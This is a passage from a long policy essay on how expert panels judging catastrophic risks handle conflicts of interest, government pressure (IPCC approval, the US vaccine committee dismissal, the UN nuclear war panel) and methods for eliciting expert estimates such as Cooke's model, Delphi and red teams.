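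Both were single investigations. Schäffer and colleagues propose a permanent audit team that would check whether a panel follows its own conflict rules and examine the panel's reports for one-sided use of the evidence. To limit delays, the team could choose reports at random or in rotation.

Auditors with access to the forms and some legal training could do the first job. The second, checking whether a report on strange matter or engineered viruses has left out inconvenient evidence, is much harder because the auditors would need to know the subject nearly as well as the authors. They would probably come from the same small field, so they would need conflict rules of their own. An audit of this kind is a second expert panel, and whoever chooses the auditors gains power over the first panel.

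The main systems combine these tools as follows:

| Body | Who sees the declarations | Past interests considered | Can company employees be full members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its managers, except when it grants an exception | None | Sometimes |
| WHO's cancer agency | Its managers, with relevant interests published | About four years | Generally only specialists without a vote, or observers |
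| European Medicines Agency | The public | Three years for most | No |
| European Food Safety Authority | The public | Two years | No |

The European agencies are stricter partly because companies' products depend directly on the agencies' conclusions. They can also recruit from Europe's thousands of pharmacologists and toxicologists.

### Why the ozone treaty invited industry in

Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has advised governments on how quickly industries can stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Many members of its committees, which cover subjects such as refrigeration and foams, work for companies that make or use the chemicals, or sell replacements.

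The companies knew things that nobody else did. An electronics manufacturer could test whether its circuit boards still worked without the usual cleaning solvent, while a university chemist could only guess. Companies also had a reason to send good engineers, who would learn early what other firms had discovered and how the rules were likely to change. In a 2003 history of the treaty, the policy scholar Edward Parson gives this arrangement much of the credit for the speed of the phase-outs. Engineers on the committees worked on the substitutes as well as assessing them, and brought back solutions their companies could use.

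Industry's stake did less harm here than it might have elsewhere. States had already agreed to restrict the chemicals, so the engineers were advising on how to replace them and how quickly. A separate panel of scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer. Some companies sold the chemicals and others sold substitutes, so a firm that claimed a chemical was irreplaceable might have to make that claim in front of a competitor.

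The arrangement caused more trouble over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill soil pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, except for uses that their governments could show were critical. A committee of experts judged the requests for exemptions, and disputes broke out over whether its members were impartial. A member's employer or clients could gain or lose depending on whether particular growers were allowed to keep a product they depended on. In 2012 the parties adopted a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines for the panel and its committees, but did not remove industry's experts.

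This history supports including people from industry on panels that study how to make a technology safer or what could replace it, but gives much less support for including them on panels that judge whether it is dangerous. The ozone treaty gave those questions to different people. An international body on engineered viruses or advanced AI could do the same by putting company engineers on a committee on safeguards and giving them no vote on the size of the risk.

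### The new panel on chemicals

Governments are now arguing about conflicts of interest again, this time over a new panel on pollution. In 2022 they agreed to create a counterpart to the IPCC for pollution, and in June 2025 they established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. It is meant to assess evidence, look for emerging problems and help poorer countries use the results. Its findings could lead others to restrict very profitable products, although the panel won't regulate anything itself.

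The chemical industry wants its scientists to take part on the same terms as others. ICCA, the international chemical industry association, asks in *Operating Principles Governing the Work of the Panel* (2023) that experts be chosen for their scientific quality and expertise, whatever their affiliation, and warns against excluding any one affiliation by default. It recommends copying the conflict-of-interest policies of the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES and the Montreal Protocol. Cefic, the industry's European association, says in *International negotiations* that it is "vital" for industry delegates to take part in the process because of their technical expertise and data.

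Schäffer and colleagues answer the argument about data. They cite a check of 1,932 files that companies submitted under the EU's main chemicals law for substances made or imported in the largest quantities. Only one file met every data requirement. They also note that manufacturers withheld studies on the toxicity of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", for decades. The panel will probably need measurements of pollution in people and the environment more than the laboratory tests in such files. Companies can also provide data without writing the assessment. They think anyone with a conflict of interest should be an observer.

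Allan, Borthakur and colleagues, in *Rethinking the science-policy interface for chemicals, waste, and pollution*, take a position between the two. They would also make industry an observer and have all authors declare their interests publicly, but they suggest that industry associations could combine their members' production plans, remove the names and give the panel a forecast of which chemicals are coming. They add that the IPCC and IPBES do not accept raw data. If the new panel adopts the same rule, companies will have to publish their data before the panel can use it, and anyone will be able to check it.

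This largely defeats the argument that industry needs seats because it has the data. Its expertise is still an argument for seats, since a published table doesn't explain how a factory works or why a substitute fails. But the panel could get that knowledge by questioning industry's engineers, or by putting them on a separate group on alternatives, as the Montreal Protocol did. ICCA's choice of the Protocol as a model supports a separate group more than it supports equal treatment on every assessment.

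The secretariat circulated UNEP's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023) more than two years before the panel first met. Governments negotiated parts of the text and left the disputed wording in brackets. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026), by a network of groups campaigning against toxic chemicals, lists the points it wanted settled:

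- whether experts must declare interests from the past four years or only current ones
- whether they declare everything, or only what they consider "significant and relevant"
- which roles the policy covers
- whether the public can see the declarations and the outcome of any investigation

The second point matters because it determines who judges which interests are relevant. If experts declare only what they think is relevant, the committee sees only the interests those experts were already worried about. This can lead to forms like the IPCC's three-word ones.

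IPEN also objected to a draft procedure for protecting commercially sensitive information. Neither the IPCC nor IPBES has such a procedure. IPEN wanted to keep a rule that private contributions to the panel's budget may not exceed public ones. That rule would still let companies provide up to half the money, although the panel's founding document requires donations to be unconditional and bars them from influencing its work.

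The first plenary met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026 and did not reach these questions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Session of the Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals* (2026) describes a week of argument over the rules of procedure. Governments elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and four-fifths of the bureau that runs the panel between sessions. They did not adopt an agenda, set up a trust fund, choose between Nairobi and Geneva for the secretariat, or agree on a date to meet again. They also postponed discussion of the expert committee that is meant to be central to the panel's scientific work.

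One obstacle was a contested election. Eastern Europe had four candidates, from Czechia, Ukraine, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Russia, and could not agree on a nominee. Russia opposed a vote that its candidate might lose. Colombia proposed borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week so that the plenary could take decisions. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, insisted on finishing the panel's own rules first, and Russia, Brazil and others also opposed Colombia's proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) blames a small group of countries for refusing to make progress on anything else. But even the EU's negotiators had planned to work on the conflict-of-interest policy only if there was time.

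About 145 people, representing 90 members of the panel and the EU, met informally in Bangkok in October to work on the rules of procedure. The Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announces an online session on 14 December to prepare for the resumed plenary. The plenary had not resumed by early December, so the panel still had no conflict-of-interest policy.

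Adopting a conflict-of-interest policy could take much longer. Governments have agreed that the panel will decide matters of substance by consensus, and a rule on who may write its reports would probably count as one. A single country with a large chemical industry could then hold out for weaker wording. The panel has already elected its chair and most of its bureau without a policy requiring them to declare their interests.

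## How can a panel stay independent of the governments that appoint it?

Governments are still negotiating the chemicals panel's conflict-of-interest policy, and the same governments will nominate its experts, set its programme of work and fund the panel. A government can steer a panel by narrowing its question, choosing or dismissing its members, withholding money or staff, delaying its report, or insisting on approving the text.

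### Pressure before anyone writes a report

A panel's mandate limits what it may study. In 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel to study the effects of nuclear war but not its likelihood, so the panel can do only half of a risk assessment. To study likelihood, the panel would have had to judge particular governments' weapons and plans, and far fewer governments would probably have voted for that mandate.

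Governments also elect the IPCC's leaders. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have the IPCC's chair, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, replaced. Watson's term ended the next year, and the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian economist and engineer, who won by 76 votes to 49. The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil brought about the change, because many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from a developing country.

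A single government can more easily control a panel's money and staff. The IPCC has a common fund, but the home country of one of each working group's co-chairs usually pays the support staff for that group, and there are three such groups. In February 2025 the US administration kept its delegation away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. NASA also ended the contract for the staff supporting one working group, which was co-chaired by NASA's chief scientist.

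Governments at that meeting also argued about when the next reports should appear. According to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*, many wanted them finished in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others worried about a shorter schedule. A government can make the same request for more time whether it needs to read a draft or wants the report to miss the negotiations. In *Delays and Disagreements*, an observer's account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Merner (2025) complains that delegates also weakened scientific language.

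### Line-by-line approval

An IPCC report can run to thousands of pages, and most politicians will see only its Summary for Policymakers, which has about 40. The governments approve that summary in stages:

1. The authors write a draft and governments comment on it. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* puts the number of comments in the thousands.
2. The authors revise the draft and send it back for a final round of written comments.
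3. Delegates and authors meet and go through the summary line by line. If a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors defend it or offer another wording that is consistent with the full report.
4. A sentence goes in once every government accepts it. Governments also accept the full report, but they do not negotiate its wording.

An ECO Magazine article calls the process gruelling. The IPCC allots five days to it, plus a reserve day that delegates often use.

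Under the rules, the authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their report, but a single government can keep a true sentence out of the summary. Governments therefore influence the summary mostly through what it omits. When they approved the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report, for example, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. The line was left out after Saudi Arabia objected, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The approved summary still attributed the warming to greenhouse gas emissions.

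A larger cut came in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, watched delegates remove almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because each controversial passage made some government uncomfortable. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. The full chapter kept the deleted material.

Berlin was unusual. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. But politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. In the one summary they followed through every stage, most changes came before the final meeting and were meant to improve clarity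 and rigour. Changes made at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, further examples and nuances of expert judgement.

These results are reassuring about the average sentence but less so about the sentences a government most wants to remove. The researchers also had a stake in the process, since one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired an IPCC working group and Mach had been on its staff.

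A study by Galiani and colleagues suggests that the policymakers' summaries overstate the science. They had three AI language models rate how strongly different documents state their conclusions, and all three rated these summaries as stronger than the IPCC's own technical summaries. Roger Pielke Jr., who opposed Friederike Otto's appointment, describes the study in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* But scientists write the first draft of both kinds of summary, so comparing the finished texts cannot show whether scientists or governments made the policymakers' summaries stronger. Both complaints could be correct if governments delete some findings and the rest lose their qualifications.

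The main argument for government approval is that governments find it harder to reject a text they have agreed to. Katharine Mach said that agreeing on every sentence "builds ownership of the science" (Carnegie Institution for Science, *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers*, 2016). De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, treats endorsement by governments as a key part of the IPCC's perceived success.

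That ownership has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the Katowice climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They could not easily claim the text had been imposed on them, but approving it had not committed them to act on it or even to welcome it.

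The veto would be a more serious problem for a panel on dangerous technologies than it is for the IPCC. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few may be building a particular technology. If the panel's most important finding were that those countries' work could kill millions of people, any one of them could keep it out of the summary.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

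Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to protect a panel's independence, but a government can use them to justify replacing the panel. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and most private health plans must cover what it recommends. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest. Two days later he appointed eight replacements. The dismissed members said that vetting a candidate had previously taken up to two years.

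Kennedy argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the members were immersed in "a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms", though not necessarily corrupt (Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions* (2025)). His department also justified removing them by saying that the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 if they had served out their terms.

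Kennedy had also said that 97 per cent of members had conflicts. Think Global Health traces the figure to a 2009 audit of forms that advisers on all CDC committees submitted in 2007. The audit found omissions on 97 per cent of the forms, which is a sign of careless paperwork and does not mean that that many advisers had conflicts. Only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported a potential conflict, from running vaccine trials, and she had recused herself from decisions on the vaccines involved.

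That August, Genevieve Kanter, Toni Mankowitz and Peter Lurie published an analysis in *JAMA* of the government's own disclosure database from 2000 to 2024. According to CIDRAP's summary, *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, the share of ACIP members reporting a financial conflict fell from a high of 42.8 per cent in the early 2000s to 5 per cent in 2024. Kennedy's complaint would therefore have been much fairer twenty years earlier. Most of the conflicts were research grants, and since 2016 fewer than 1 per cent of members had reported personal income from vaccine makers.

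The study counted only what members reported, so it would have missed anything they left out. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* explains that the database was not very detailed and may also have included ties the government does not class as conflicts.

Counting financial ties also cannot test Kennedy's broader argument that the members shared an outlook favourable to industry. Such an outlook would be an intellectual interest, and it is a reasonable concern. But almost anyone who has spent a career on vaccines could face the same charge, so a minister could use it to dismiss any expert. Kennedy also applied it unevenly, since some of his appointees had been paid witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers, a more direct financial interest than most of the grants.

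### What the courts did

The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. In January 2026 the government made its largest decision, cutting the number of vaccines the CDC recommends for all children, without consulting the committee, even though it had chosen the members itself. Its lawyers argued that ACIP was a "purely advisory entity", according to *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026).

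The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments, all the new committee's votes, and the January changes. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be fairly balanced, and Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*).

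The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had the authority to suspend them. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Another judge asked whether the doctors would still have been harmed if the committee had recommended exactly what they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee's membership would still be unbalanced. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, reports this exchange; co-author Robert Malone is one of the suspended members.

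The court had not ruled by 10 November (The Vaccine Court, 2026, *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*). The lawsuit had restored the old recommendations, but in early December ACIP was still frozen and the CDC was looking for new members. ACIP has not met since December 2025, and its next meeting is scheduled for late February 2027. Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine has gone on sale without a recommendation, so private insurers need not pay for it (Money Talks News, *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*).

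Other administrations have replaced whole committees. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the head of the EPA under President Biden removed the members of two scientific boards in 2021, that a court rejected a challenge from some of them, and that the Trump administration cleared the boards again in 2025. These precedents do not excuse poorly qualified replacements, but they suggest that the problem is wider than one health secretary.

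### The EPA's rule on grants

Some of the scientists whom the EPA removed in 2021 had joined its boards under a conflict-of-interest rule from October 2017. Scott Pruitt, then head of the agency, had barred anyone who held an EPA grant from its advisory committees, arguing that people who depend on an agency's money cannot advise it independently. Critics of the Brookhaven panel had made much the same argument.

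But Pruitt's rule addressed only dependence on EPA grants. A university scientist with an EPA grant had to give up the grant or the seat, while a scientist paid by a company that the EPA regulates could keep the money and the seat. The rule also exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received EPA grants.

Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. A federal judge in New York struck down the ban on grant-holders because the agency had not explained why it was abandoning its long practice of letting them serve. The EPA did not appeal. In a separate case, the appeals court in Washington faulted the agency's reasoning. The appeals court in Boston, which is now considering the vaccine case, revived a lawsuit in which the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule left the committees unbalanced.

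None of these courts held that an agency may never exclude its own grant-holders, so a better-explained rule might have survived. Pruitt's rule had been in force for more than two years by then, long enough to change who sat on the boards. A court can make an official give reasons, but usually after the new members have begun work.

### The panel on nuclear war

The UN's panel on nuclear war has more protection on paper, although several of the most powerful states did not want it. In November 2024, 144 states voted for it in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, while France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour and the other five nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) by Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group that had lobbied for the panel.

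The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), let governments, scientific institutions and individuals propose candidates. The Secretary-General then appointed 21 of them, with advice from UN agencies. The members are unpaid, serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to operate "free from political influence". They will publish their own report, which the Assembly will only "consider", so no government can veto any part of it.

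Panel members who serve in a personal capacity can still have ties to their governments. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 members, at least six of whom have posts at government agencies or laboratories. One works at Los Alamos and another at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, both of which design nuclear weapons. Their governments could put pressure on them without contacting the panel.

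Other members have ties to the disarmament movement. The chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, once helped to lead Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the first meeting that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025)). That is one of the questions the panel is supposed to answer. Tomonaga's experience is valuable evidence, but a government that dislikes the report will quote that remark against it. The resolution calls for impartiality but has no rule on conflicts of interest.

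The panel first met in September 2025 and divided into three working groups, covering the physical effects of explosions, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and economic and social consequences. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, said that its specialists' fields ranged from atmospheric science to animal health. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and had sessions scheduled in Geneva in September. Its report is due before the General Assembly in 2027. No government has to agree to the text, which will also make it easy for the nuclear powers that opposed the study to ignore it.

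### Which safeguards would help?

Fixed terms did not protect the vaccine committee, because Kennedy could dismiss its members before their terms ended. Terms help most when they are staggered and officials cannot cut them short. If a panel has 15 members with five-year terms and three leave each year, a new government needs three years to appoint a majority. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI all serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so whoever controls the next round of appointments could replace them all at once.

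A rule that officials may dismiss members only for cause would probably have made the biggest difference to ACIP. Kennedy would have needed evidence against each member, and only one had declared a potential conflict. Someone other than the minister would have to judge the evidence, since a minister who wants a member gone is likely to find any cause sufficient. But the rule would also protect bad appointees. If it had covered the members Kennedy appointed, his successor might have had to keep them, so the rule should come with a check on qualifications before appointment.

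Science academies could supply that check, for instance by proposing three candidates for each seat and letting officials choose. This would have made it hard to fill a vaccine committee with people who knew little about vaccines. But academies tend to honour the established leaders of a field, who have the largest intellectual stake in it. Some academies are not independent either, such as Russia's, whose research institutes were taken over by the government in 2013. An international panel would do better to accept nominations from several academies and from outside them.

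Pooled funding limits what one government can do by withholding money. If ten governments each pay a tenth of the budget in advance and none can earmark its share, the panel can survive losing any one of them. The pool also has to cover staff, whose funding was the IPCC's weak point in 2025. The nuclear panel needs less money because its members are unpaid, but they depend on their employers to give them time.

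Publishing dissent takes a panel almost no effort. Osterholm's objections to the bird flu decision became public because somebody leaked his letter, and publishing minority opinions would make such leaks unnecessary. A government could abuse this practice by appointing one loyal member to dissent from everything, so readers need to see the reasons and the number of members on each side.

The same openness could keep most of the benefit of governments' approval without giving them a veto. The panel would first publish its own summary under its members' names. Governments could then negotiate and endorse a second version, and anyone could see which sentences they had removed.

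## How can a panel judge a catastrophe that has never happened?

Even a panel that nobody has pressured can misjudge the risk of a global catastrophe, and the error is hard to detect. An insurer can compare its estimate of house fires with last year's fires, and an engineer can load a steel beam until it breaks, but a panel has no record of global catastrophes to compare its estimate with and cannot stage one as a test. As with the colliders, the absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, partly because nobody would be left to record one that had killed everyone.

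Estimates made on so little evidence can differ enormously. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, critics of the bird flu experiments, and Ron Fouchier, who had carried out one of them, estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic. They used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes control. According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), the estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. A panel containing all three would have needed to find out which inputs they disagreed about, and why.

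### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

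In their example, one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

- **Sound argument:** one in a billion × 999 in 1,000 = just under one in a billion
- **Flawed argument:** one in 1,000 × one in 1,000 = one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total.

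The formula also applies when experts call a disaster impossible, as Hans Bethe did with the ignition of the atmosphere. The term for a sound argument is then zero, but the term for a flawed argument remains. The correction hardly matters for everyday risks, where an estimate of 10 per cent might become 10.001 per cent.

### How often are careful arguments flawed?

Nobody has counted the errors in safety reports, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. Journals retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. By one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though they know a mistake can kill. From these figures, Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that risk analysts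 make an error in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations. The CERN group's argument about Brookhaven's collider took around 30 steps. Even at 1 error per 10,000 steps, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

A calculation with correct arithmetic can still be wrong if the model leaves something out. In 1954 Los Alamos physicists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The underlying theory can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth, Lord Kelvin used the planet's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old.

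These examples show that capable people make serious mistakes even when lives depend on the result, but they are a poor guide to how likely any particular report is to contain one. Most of the figures come from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may do better. Many errors also don't change a report's conclusion. For example, five years after Brookhaven's collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case had ignored survivor bias. Their corrected limit on the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the CERN group's original limit.

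### Objections to the formula

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could equally mean the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that a risk stated as one in a billion can be only slightly lower but could be far higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no activity could ever pass. They answer that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two arguments by physicists who trained together and rely on the same theory may well share a flaw.

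Critics also say that following the formula would rule out dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the stated risk of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent chance would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

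The hardest number to defend is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider we have very little idea what it is. Yet it largely determines the answer, as this table shows for a report that states one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
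| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore both use the formula and get results that differ by a factor of 50,000. The formula is still useful because it helps a panel question the specialists about what would protect us if a given step failed.

Estimates for AI raise a different problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so worries about chasing minute risks do not apply. But these figures can be hard to check. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues report 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, which is an average of beliefs rather than the result of a calculation, and they warn readers not to treat it as a calibrated frequency. How a panel collects and combines such beliefs therefore matters a great deal.

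### Testing the experts

The Dutch-based risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that treats experts like instruments and calibrates them before use:

1. The organisers write questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or soon will.
2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.
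3. The organisers score the answers. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is overconfident. Among accurate experts, those with narrower ranges score higher.
4. The experts answer the questions the panel really cares about in the same way, and the organisers give more weight to those who scored well.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but combining their full ranges of uncertainty gave a figure close to 200. The method matters because a simple average can produce an answer that none of the experts believes. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6.

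In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi analysed 49 such studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was slightly better at producing ranges that contained the truth as often as they should. For single best guesses, a plain average of the experts' middle estimates was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted answer, and 1.46 times as far as an equally weighted combination of full ranges. Most of this gain therefore came from having experts state their uncertainty, which any panel could do without ranking its members.

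Testing experts is still worthwhile, because expertise does not guarantee good judgement about uncertainty. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among each panel's members and found that luck could not explain the differences between good and bad performers.

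Most of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, and it concerns questions whose answers can be checked. An organiser can test a virologist on how many laboratory infections a country recorded last year, but has no past cases for testing estimates about an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people. Experts who do well on the first kind of question might not do well on the second. The method also gives limited protection against conflicts of interest. A virologist has no reason to slant an answer about last year's infections, but may have a strong reason to slant one about whether the field should continue, and a high test score would give that answer extra weight. In some studies a single expert received all the weight. Those studies did especially well in the tests, but governments would be unlikely to accept one person's estimate as an international panel's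 finding.

The method is probably most useful for the ordinary steps that lead towards a catastrophe, such as how often safety equipment fails or how quickly hospitals notice an outbreak.

### Anonymous rounds

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of a meeting while removing the pressure to agree with the most senior or talkative person. Experts give estimates anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their estimates over two or three rounds. The result is the average or median of the final answers.

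Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted five experimental studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings, one in which they were less accurate, and one tie. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Many of the subjects were students asked for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, and in one experiment people became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field but less accurate on others. Experts might therefore benefit more than these results suggest, if they do understand the subject.

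The feedback that the facilitator circulates also affects how members revise their answers. Rowe and Wright found in their own experiment that people who saw others' reasons changed their answers less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A member who sees only an average can tell how far her answer is from it, but can't judge whether she should change it. Rowe and Wright recommend using 5 to 20 experts from varied specialities and, unlike Cooke, weighting their answers equally.

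A newer version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two private estimates. Members give a lowest plausible value, a highest and a best guess, discuss their differences, and then revise alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to get estimates for the steps in AI risk models, without requiring experts to agree or change their first answers. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites evidence that groups using IDEA can accurately predict which scientific findings other researchers will be able to repeat. This is a fair test of the procedure, but failed replications are far more common than global catastrophes.

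A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) tried replacing the experts with AI language models playing different specialists. They hid an AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked the models to predict it from other agents' scores. The two leading models they used were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, but their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. The models agreed with panels of human experts on most questions and differed from them most on distant projections, where the humans were also least certain.

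A panel could use such models to rerun an estimate when new evidence arrives. In one case, Lorenz and Fritz traced a gap between the models' estimates and those of human experts to an ambiguous question, and got consistent estimates after rewording the question. But a panel on AI that used commercial models would be relying on products of the companies it was judging.

One way to test an estimate that has no known answer would also work for human panels. The test checks whether the same procedure gives accurate answers to similar questions whose answers are known, and whether its estimates move in the right direction when evidence is added or removed. Passing does not prove an estimate right, but a panel whose answer stays the same whatever evidence it sees has failed the test.

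### Setting two teams against each other

People who ask for risk estimates don't necessarily check them for mistakes, so Ord and colleagues also support Francesco Calogero's proposal to use two teams. A "blue" team would make the main assessment, and a "red" team would argue that there is a danger. The teams would take turns criticising each other's work and revising their own. Ord and colleagues think this method and others, such as independent recalculation, could often make errors many times rarer, but they cite no trial that measured the effect.

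The US Department of Energy tried something similar in 1977 to compare eleven fusion reactor designs. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a separate panel scored the physics, the technology and how desirable the reactor would be. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased, according to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*. But some critics misunderstood their role or did not take it seriously enough. Others came round to a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Decker counted this in the procedure's favour because these critics were behaving like scientists rather than lawyers.

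The department was choosing promising designs, not assessing a catastrophe, and nobody ran an ordinary review for comparison. Its example is more useful as a warning about half-hearted critics. A red team that has little time, or whose members depend on the blue team for their next job, could make a weak case for danger, and the panel might then take its failure to persuade them as evidence of safety. The panel should ask the red team what it didn't have time or data to check.

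### The science court

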